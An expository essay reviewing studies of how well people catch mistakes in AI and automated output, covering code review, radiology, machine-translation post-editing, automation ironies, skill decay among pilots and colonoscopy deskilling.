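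A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code might be more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 software practitioners, who had an average of seven years' experience. An eye tracker recorded where the practitioners looked as they reviewed four Python files that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and each passage carried the label for only some of the reviewers.

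The reviewers spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer for the more complex ones. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that the reviewers read no more thoroughly. Most said the label did not change what they looked for. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the reviewers found. Earlier research they cite links longer looks at buggy code with finding more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

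Few controlled experiments compare how reviewers with different levels of experience check AI-generated code and report both the faults they found and the false alarms they raised. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest. Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and read the description of a third task without doing it. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

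| Code the participant checked | Planted faults found | Wrong markings | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 3 of 127 | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 4 of 116 | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 17 of 134 | 87.2 seconds |

Someone who receives AI-written code from a colleague is in roughly the same position as the people in the bottom row, who missed a third of the faults. An AI had written the ready-made solution for two of the three tasks. People who checked unfamiliar code clearly did worse both at finding faults and at avoiding wrong markings. The wrong markings are a share of all the places people marked, not a false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

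Programmers who wrote the code have an advantage partly because they remember it. Participants said they remembered the original for 59% of the faults they found in code they wrote alone, and for 34% in code from the chatbot. Memory helps them notice a line that a researcher has changed, but a programmer who made the mistake would remember the faulty line as correct. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how well programmers find their own mistakes. Writing code may help in a more lasting way, since five participants thought that errors they had made while programming taught them where to look.

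Programmers who rated their general programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37% less time per fault. Each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time, so by these estimates one point of self-rated skill offset about nine years of experience. Self-rated skill in Java made no clear difference.

This doesn't show that working longer makes people worse at finding faults. The analysis estimates the effect of years among people with the same self-rated skill, such as two programmers who both rate themselves four out of five, one after two years and the other after twelve. The second programmer may have improved more slowly, judged their own work more harshly or spent much of the time managing people. Someone who reads more cautiously also takes longer to find each fault. When Oertel and colleagues left out the unseen code and added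 participants' ratings of how well they understood each solution, the effect of years was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

Other recent findings on experience are just as mixed. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programmers who rated their Python skill higher were not significantly better at matching their confidence to the quality of AI-written code. The estimate favoured them, but the data were compatible with anything from almost no benefit to one twice as large.

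*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who fixed bugs with and without AI help. Those with less than five years of programming experience did much better with it, while the more experienced did somewhat better without it. But total years of programming don't show how well someone knows a particular language, and people who had long used Eiffel, the language in the experiment, seemed to gain most from the AI, although the results varied too much to be sure.

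### Which mistakes are hard to see?

How much a reviewer's experience helps also depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who use language models. Respondents found most faults in AI-written code easy to identify. The hardest to diagnose came from misinterpreting the request, relying on an unconfirmed assumption or leaving out an unusual case, and these were also the most like human mistakes.

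This suggests that what experienced reviewers know about human mistakes still applies, contrary to what Spinellis feared. However, survey respondents can describe only the faults they eventually noticed. Most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed that a program failed to handle an unusual case, a negative number of vacation days, even though a person had planted the fault.

Experience helps only if someone reviews the output. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined changes that AI coding agents made to public projects on GitHub. More than half of the accepted changes in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. But for 40% of the agents' changes, the only human reviewer was the developer who had requested the change, compared with about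 22% for changes written by people.

The developer who asked an agent for a change knows what they requested and may have seen the code being written. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues suggests that this helps somewhat, but the developer may also be the person least likely to ask whether the request was a good idea. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the way researchers count can reverse such trends. Agents' changes receive more independent review than people's changes if the developer who asked for the change counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

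Experienced reviewers can also be biased by who wrote the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior developer had written it. Telling them that the author had used AI made no difference. Senior reviewers penalised junior authors about as much as other reviewers did. Judging code by its source could also lead reviewers to approve it too readily when they think highly of that source. An AI reviewer may not help either, since *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones.

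### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Experiments in radiology measure automation bias more directly, because researchers can give radiologists a wrong answer and count how often they adopt it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

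| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high, which in a clinic could send healthy women for unnecessary tests.

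The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the results don't show how well each group would have done alone. They also don't show whether the very experienced radiologists rejected bad advice because they trusted it less or because they could see more in the image. That group had only five people, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The test was also severe, because the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time and a clinic would be unlikely to keep using a system that inaccurate.

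Experience would look less valuable if the AI made fewer mistakes. With the AI wrong 30% of the time, as in the experiment, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time overall and the inexperienced about 62%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and everyone followed it as readily as before, those figures would be about 80% and 77%. A hospital comparing average accuracy might conclude that it hardly needs experienced readers, even though they would still be far better on the cases the AI gets wrong. People might also trust a more reliable AI more, and so be less likely to catch its mistakes.

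Distrusting AI advice isn't enough to protect people from its mistakes. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube, Harini Suresh and colleagues showed chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 265 doctors, 138 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. They told some of the doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while the other doctors did not. But inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse in both groups, whichever source the doctors were told it came from.

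*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Feiyang Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares the performance of 140 radiologists with and without AI on 15 chest X-ray diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from AI help. Radiologists who did worse on their own did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors strongly influenced the radiologists' performance, and its inaccurate predictions made them less accurate overall.

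In the mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI's advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI help. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. Someone who rejects much of an AI's bad advice may also reject some of its good advice. An experienced radiologist who loses little from the AI's mistakes and gains little from its correct answers could therefore have the same overall result as a novice who loses and gains a lot.

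More recent trials of doctors using AI mostly address related questions. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those with error-free advice. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. It tests whether such screening works, not whether senior radiologists catch more of the AI's mistakes than junior ones.

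### Why years are a poor guide

These studies define experience in so many ways that a single verdict on it would mislead. For code, the results look like this:

| What researchers measured | What went with a higher value |
|---|---|
| Years as a professional developer | No clear difference (Braz and colleagues), or slightly slower fault-finding at equal self-rated skill (Oertel and colleagues) |
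| Years of Java, or self-rated skill in it | No clear difference (Braz and colleagues, Oertel and colleagues) |
| Self-rated programming skill | Faster fault-finding (Oertel and colleagues) |
| How often the person now reviews code | More vulnerabilities found (Braz and colleagues) |
| Total reviews the person has done for the project | More security flaws missed (Paul and colleagues) |
| Share of earlier reviews of the same file | More security flaws caught (Paul and colleagues) |

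Knowing the file and the type of flaw seems to matter more than years of experience. Braz and colleagues also found that reviewers who were familiar with vulnerabilities, had taken security courses or kept their knowledge up to date were more likely to spot the SQL injection. Someone can acquire that knowledge in a few months, while a programmer with twenty years of experience may lack it. Years of experience also don't measure how much feedback people received on the errors they missed, or whether they still practise. Research on colonoscopy raises the possibility that doctors lose some skill after a short period of working with AI.

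Experience could be essential early in a career and still show no effect in studies like these. Suppose that a programmer's d′ for one kind of fault rises from 1 to 2 over the first three years and then stays there. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate would rise from about 26% to about 64%. But among reviewers with three to twenty years of experience, the number of years would not predict the hit rate. About three-quarters of the people in the experiment by Braz and colleagues had been professional developers for at least three years. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had a wider range of experience, with some near the start of their training, which may be one reason why experience made a visible difference there.

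The evidence suggests that experience helps people find the kinds of faults they already know, in work they know well. Further years after the early part of a career seem to add little on their own, although most of the studies are too small or too indirect to rule out a modest benefit. In mammography, radiologists with long experience were much less likely to adopt an AI's wrong answer, but they still did so fairly often. The code experiments provide little evidence about this kind of deference, because reviewers looked for faults without first seeing an AI's verdict.

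These comparisons also cannot show whether checkers must be able to produce the work, because they leave out people who have only learned to check it. Oertel and colleagues accepted only people with basic Java skills, and the radiologists had medical training. The studies therefore compare people who can do the work with others who have done it for longer.

An employer would learn more about whether someone can catch an AI's mistakes by testing them on a mixture of sound and faulty work than by reading their CV. The test would need to be fairly long, though. If a reviewer catches 70% of faulty items on average, their score on a test with 20 faulty items could easily fall anywhere between 50% and 90%, and even with 100 faulty items the uncertainty would be about nine points either way.

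## Can someone correct a machine translation without being able to translate?

Translation is a cleaner test than programming or radiology because a person can have some of the skills it requires without the others. Translating a Chinese medical article into English requires knowledge of Chinese, good written English and some knowledge of medicine. Many English-speaking doctors have the last two but know no Chinese. They can't translate the article, but they can read a machine translation and try to correct it.

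Translators call this work post-editing. A post-editor checks a machine translation for fluency, which is how well it reads in its own language, and adequacy, which is whether it says what the original says. Anyone with good English can judge the fluency of an English translation, but judging its adequacy requires comparing it with the original, and someone who can't read the original has to guess.

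Suppose a French lease contains the first of these sentences and a machine produces the second:

- *Le locataire peut résilier le bail moyennant un préavis de trois mois.*
- The tenant may terminate the lease by giving one month's notice.

Suppose a machine translates the notice period in a French lease, *trois mois* (three months), as "one month." The English is fluent and one month is a common notice period, so a property lawyer reading only the translation would have no reason to question it unless another clause mentions the period. A teenager with a year of French could catch the mistake by comparing the numbers, despite being unable to translate the lease.

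Older systems often produced clumsy English where they had mistranslated the original, so readers could treat awkward phrasing as a sign that the meaning might be wrong. As machine translations become more fluent, readers have less of this evidence to go on.

### Students who read neither Arabic nor Chinese

Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, asked ten students at the University of Edinburgh to turn machine translations of eight short news stories into correct English. None of them knew Arabic or Chinese, the original languages. Judges compared each sentence with a professional translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning. The students got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones right, while other professional translators scored 61% and 66% on the same test.

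The judges were strict, which partly explains why even professionals failed a third of the time. They rejected the headline "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead", though it seems to match the reference in every respect. The best student got half the sentences right in each language, about as many as the weakest professional got right in Arabic. But each person translated so few sentences that individual scores could easily be off by ten points.

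The students did much better on some stories than on others. On an Arabic story about Iraqi politics, they got around 42% of the sentences right, and the professionals got 50%. On a Chinese story about genetics and irregular heartbeats, the students got about 18% and the professionals 61%. Koehn takes this as a hint that subject knowledge matters. The students had probably read more news about Iraq than about genetics. He didn't test what they knew, though, and the machine translation of the Iraqi story was also closer to the reference translation.

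Students who corrected a machine translation without the original could not recover names. In a story about the White House, the machine translated the name Johndroe as "Strong zhuo", and some students changed this to "Qiang Zhuo", which looks like a plausible Chinese name. A later reader might have noticed that "Strong zhuo" was wrong but would have no reason to question "Qiang Zhuo". Correcting a translation without the original can therefore make its errors harder to find.

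People who know the original language still make mistakes. One professional wrote that Mumbai had received 243 centimetres of rain in two days, or nearly eight feet, where the reference had 243 millimetres. A reader who knew no Chinese but had a rough idea of how much rain is plausible could have questioned that figure.

### What an expert in the subject can repair

Schwartz (2014), in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, had a subject expert who knew no French correct machine translations of a French research article about using machine translation on a literary work. For each of 241 segments, mostly single sentences, the expert, a native English speaker, saw three translations from different systems and wrote one English version.

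The expert was confident about 209 segments and marked the other 32 for someone who read French. A bilingual judge found that 202 of the 209 fully conveyed the original. That is far better than the Edinburgh students did, although French is easier to machine-translate into English than Arabic or Chinese, and the two experiments used different standards. Having three versions of every sentence to compare probably helped too.

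The seven failures were mostly small, and one was a web address with a missing space. In another, *lecteur*, which can mean a reader or a media player, became "player" in a sentence that later mentioned readers. The expert could have caught that from the English alone. A third sentence said that current techniques "continue to improve", where the French said that they make ever-better translations possible. The English left out a clause but read well, and an expert would agree with either statement.

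Schwartz proposes using such experts for triage, so that the bilingual person handles only the doubtful sentences. That would save a lot of work, but the expert was sure about all seven of the sentences that failed, so triage would have missed them. The experiment covered one person and one document. Nobody scored the raw machine translations, so we know how few errors remained but not how many the expert found.

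The choice of documents can also make people who can't read the original look better at correcting translations than they are. Schwartz reanalysed an earlier experiment in which eight people who didn't know Russian corrected translations from Russian into English. Some of the documents were originally in English, and professionals had translated them into Russian for the test. Judges accepted 71% of the sentences from those documents and 57% of the sentences from documents that Russians had written.

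The strongest evidence that a translation can be checked without the original comes from *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025). Four professional translators marked the errors in Brazilian Portuguese translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages, seeing only the Portuguese. A week later they repeated the task with the English beside it. The researchers classed 325 of the 333 reported errors, or 98%, as detectable from the Portuguese alone. For example, a help page told customers how to buy as a *hóspede*, a hotel guest.

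The remaining eight included some bad ones. A "steep" mountain ridge became "incredible", and one translation dropped a sentence telling customers they need an account to bid in an auction.

The 98% is probably an overestimate of what people find without the original. When the four translators reviewed a single system's output, one marked 6 errors from the Portuguese alone and 17 with the English. When they compared two systems, another marked 29 errors in one system's output without the English and only 13 with it, so some of the 29 may have been false alarms. The average counts were similar, but the errors may not have been the same. The four were also professional translators who knew English, so they may have recognised the English "guest" behind *hóspede*, which a Portuguese speaker without English couldn't do.

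The figure also depends on the translation system. If a better system made a tenth as many visible errors but just as many invisible ones, about a fifth of its errors would be undetectable without the original, even though it made far fewer errors overall.

### When the checker can't read the translation

Often the checker can read the original but not the translation. An American doctor who doesn't read Chinese, for example, can't judge even the fluency of a machine's Chinese version of her discharge instructions. Two common aids are quality estimation and back-translation. Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human one. In back-translation, a machine turns the Chinese back into English so that the doctor can compare the two English versions. This can mislead her, because the second translation may add an error of its own or hide one in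 the Chinese.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested back-translation and automatic quality estimates as aids for 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions with their Google translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of the aids. The researchers had picked sentences likely to cause trouble, and bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

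| What the instruction was about | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

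Back-translation helped physicians far more than quality estimates did with the dangerous sentences. The quality software gave its lowest rating to only two of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk. Yet physicians who saw the software's ratings did better overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a score with a maximum of 100 that adds points for confident correct decisions and subtracts them for confident wrong ones. The score rose from about 11 to 20 with quality estimates but only from about 8 to 9 with back-translation, which left both groups far from reliable.

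The two results are consistent if back-translation mainly made physicians more likely to reject any translation, because odd English could make them reject sound translations as well as faulty ones. Rejecting more translations may still be better in a hospital, since an unnecessary call to an interpreter does less harm than a wrong dose.

Newer aids are meant to show which content changed. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. One aid was a table of questions that an AI wrote about the English text, with answers from the original and from the back-translation. If the original said to isolate for ten days and the back-translation said two, the table would show both numbers.

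This table improved decisions more than AI-written explanations or highlighting of suspect Spanish words did. Highlighting didn't reliably help, perhaps because a coloured word means little to someone who can't read it. People still recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. The researchers planted the errors, so the results may not apply to the mistakes current systems make.

### Do professional translators find more errors?

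Many evaluations of translation systems have relied on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-examine entries from a 2020 translation contest, along with several human translations. In the contest, crowd workers had judged Chinese-to-English translations by comparing them with a reference translation, without using the Chinese, and had ranked a human translation last of nine. Six professionals, who marked individual errors while consulting the Chinese, ranked the same translation second of ten, behind another human translation.

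That comparison changed the method as well as the people. A fairer comparison had both groups use the same scale from 0 to 6. For English-to-German translations, the crowd workers rated all ten entries fairly good, with averages between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a similar pattern in a project covering 11 languages, where crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

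The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study also rated how serious each error was. In the Chinese-to-English translations, they rated 69% of accuracy errors as major, compared with about 11% of fluency errors. For English to German, the figures were 24% and 2%. A reader without the original is best placed to find fluency errors, which the professionals less often rated as major.

The 2020 systems and the ones Koehn and Schwartz used came before today's large language models, so these results are out of date about machine translation systems. The results are still useful for showing what different checkers miss.

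Professional translators don't always do better than people who know the subject, even when both can read the original. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups correcting French translations of English abstracts about natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. One group consisted of 16 researchers in that field. The other had four people, drawn from translators, linguists, and students and teachers of translation. Both groups corrected the same 24 abstracts, translated by conventional systems such as DeepL. Their counts work out as follows:

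| What happened to the machine's text | Researchers | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages they corrected | 72% | 54% |
| Faulty passages they changed but left wrong | 8% | 9% |
| Faulty passages they left alone | 19% | 37% |
| Sound passages they made worse | 33 passages | 26 passages |

The researchers' versions averaged 87 out of 100 for quality and the translators' averaged 78, compared with 62 for the unedited machine output. Terminology, where knowing the field helps most, was the biggest difficulty. But the translators' versions were more faithful to the original meaning, while the researchers more often left things out or translated too literally.

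This result doesn't show that subject knowledge matters more than translation skill. Minder and colleagues encouraged the researchers to work on their own papers, and many therefore already knew what the text was supposed to say. The other group had only four people, so one weak member could noticeably lower its results, and a single person was responsible for all the errors in the most serious category.

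### Correcting what language models write

Language models have improved the first drafts that checkers correct. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) compared five English versions of texts that 33 Japanese companies had written for investors. Two professional evaluators found the fewest errors in a ChatGPT version post-edited to a written specification, and the most in the official translations, which had frequent style problems. So a checker can't assume that the human version is a reliable standard for comparison, although two evaluators are too few to establish the size of the difference.

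*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) studied AI translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in Greek in the second century. Excluding catastrophically wrong passages, 86% of the explanatory prose met the study's more lenient standard. Critical errors were common in passages full of rare technical terms, even when the rest of the translation was adequate. Software can find such passages by counting how often each word occurs in surviving Greek texts. A reader without Greek would then know which claims to doubt, but would still need other scholarship to find out which drug or disease a term refers to.

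It is less clear whether professionals still catch more of these errors than bilingual amateurs. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) recruited bilingual specialists instead of crowd workers because of Freitag and colleagues' findings, which concern systems from 2020. A direct test would have both groups check the same recent translations.

AI can also post-edit translations. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) reports that language models can match human post-editors when given simple instructions. But in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed about 52% of the segments in human drafts, while language models changed between 87% and 99%. An editor that changes nearly every segment may improve the text, but a person can't use its changes to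 identify which sentences were wrong.

A machine's draft seems to influence even people who can translate. *Post-editese* (2019) compared texts across five translation directions and found that post-edited translations are simpler and more uniform than translations from scratch, and keep more traces of the original language.

That study compared texts, not the people who produced them, so it doesn't show whether post-editing weakens the ability to translate. Post-editors practise comparing two languages closely, which could maintain their ability to judge adequacy even as they get less practice at finding their own wording. To find out, researchers would have to test the same translators before and after a long period of post-editing, both on translating unaided and on finding errors in someone else's translation.

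## What happens to checkers who stop doing the work?

Post-editors still work in both of their languages all day, but other checkers end up much further from the work they used to do. Someone who once ran part of a chemical plant by hand may now spend most shifts watching a computer run it. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this person may be badly placed to notice when the computer goes wrong.

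### The operator who only watches

Engineers automate a plant partly because they think a computer will be more reliable than the operators. But they can't automate everything, so they leave the operators to watch the system and take over if it fails.

Experienced operators can move a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while novices overcorrect and make it swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may adjust the process like a novice and struggle to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own overcorrection. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

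To work out what has gone wrong, a person needs to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people recall this knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

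Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer may similarly click "approve" on a hundred AI drafts without noticing what they say.

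The operator also has to judge a system that the company installed because it does the job better. If a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge says the operator can only ask whether the decisions seem acceptable, and calls this "an impossible task".

Most of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had run plants by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A company can therefore automate, see no problem for years, and discover how much it depended on those people only after they have left. The same could happen with today's senior programmers.

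She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

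Bainbridge's argument only partly fits people who check AI output. A lawyer can spend an afternoon on a draft contract and send it back instead of taking over, and she observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. But her argument about knowledge still applies to the lawyer, because extra time doesn't help someone who no longer remembers what to look for.

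### Lost skill, lost awareness and deference

Suppose a programmer stops writing code, spends a year approving an AI's changes, and then misses a serious bug. They may have lost some of the skill needed to recognise it. They may still have that skill but no longer understand how the program works, because it has accumulated changes they never thought through. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Or they may have noticed something odd and let it pass because they trusted the AI, which is automation bias.

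*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats losing skill, losing track of the code, and deferring to the AI as different problems. A manager could tell them apart with simple tests. If a programmer finds fewer planted bugs than a year ago in a short, self-contained program, with no AI verdict to look at, they have probably lost skill. If they do well on that program but badly on their team's code, and recover after a few days of reading it, they had lost track of the code. If they find bugs when they review the code first but miss them after seeing that the AI has approved it, they are deferring to the AI.

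Practice restores lost skill, and time to catch up restores awareness, but neither would stop someone from deferring to the AI. Gan and Gan cite research showing that training and instructions have not prevented deference either. People can also put in less effort when they expect the machine to catch what they miss. Most studies of people who work with automation measure only whether performance fell, so it is hard to know whether the cause was lost skill, lost awareness, deference or reduced effort.

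### Which skills fade fastest

Studies of forgetting come closest to isolating lost skill. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from about 50 articles in which people learned a skill, stopped using it, and were then tested again. On average they scored about 0.95 standard deviations lower the second time, so the average person after the break did about as well as someone who had outscored a sixth of the group at the end of training.

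People lost almost no skill after breaks of up to a day and more than one standard deviation after breaks of more than a year, but the loss didn't grow steadily in between. It was larger after one to seven days than after one to three months, probably because the studies with longer breaks tested different tasks. Half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and only three from breaks of more than a year. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

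Arthur and colleagues also compared kinds of task and test. The losses are in standard deviations:

| What differed | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Physical: 0.75 | Mental: 1.15 |
| How researchers scored it | Speed: 0.32 | Accuracy: 1.00 |
| The test | Recognising the answer: 0.85 | Recalling the answer: 0.96 |

Checking a contract is a mental task in which accuracy matters more than speed, so this evidence suggests the skill should fade fairly quickly. The bottom row is the closest these results come to comparing checking with producing. People taking a recognition test only have to identify the right answer, while those taking a recall test have to produce it. Recognition declined slightly less, but the difference is small and only 19 of the results came from recognition tests. Recognising an answer is also closer to confirming an error than to detecting one.

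Most of these people had learned a task in a laboratory, which is very different from having done it for 20 years. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues discuss found that people forget more slowly if they keep practising a skill after mastering it, as most professionals do. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) estimates that people who don't use a skill with a physical component lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. A radiologist or lawyer who checks work every day still uses some of the skill, so these rates could greatly overstate their loss.

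### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are a better comparison because they learned to fly by hand, have long experience and now supervise machines that do much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots could still control the aircraft well. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. When the pilots flew an arrival this way, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 chances, compared with never on autopilot. They strayed from the assigned speed seven times, compared with four on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

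The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and follows the planned route. None of them ever practised navigating without it. Fifteen tuned the older radio equipment correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use it. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land has to break off the approach, three descended below the minimum height, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots mainly struggled to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

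Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the system that warns pilots about failed instruments, and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Worked out the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
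| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, including those who rarely practised dealing with failed instruments. This suggests that the ability to detect a problem may outlast the ability to work out what it is and respond. However, the study did not record how quickly they noticed. Most of them had flown so far off altitude, or so close to a stall, that a different warning went off, and some may have spoken up only then. Pilots also expect trouble more in a simulator than on a routine flight.

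The study didn't test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had worked without automation, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Navigating by radio may be harder than steering. But the pattern agrees with a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to a good standard and then stopped flying for four months. They kept control of the aircraft but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position.

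Even control of the aircraft probably benefits from practice. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total flying experience. Regulators already require airline pilots to have made a minimum number of recent takeoffs and landings.

### Finding polyps after the AI is switched off

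The best-known evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. The AI marked possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out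 the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. There were 795 examinations before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. All four centres declined, but by very different amounts, as the published counts show:

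| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Detection rate without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The centres with the highest starting rates fell most. This could be because doctors who find more can lose more. It could also be regression to the mean, in which a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to fall back towards its normal rate. The same pattern appears among the doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean and advise caution about these smaller comparisons.

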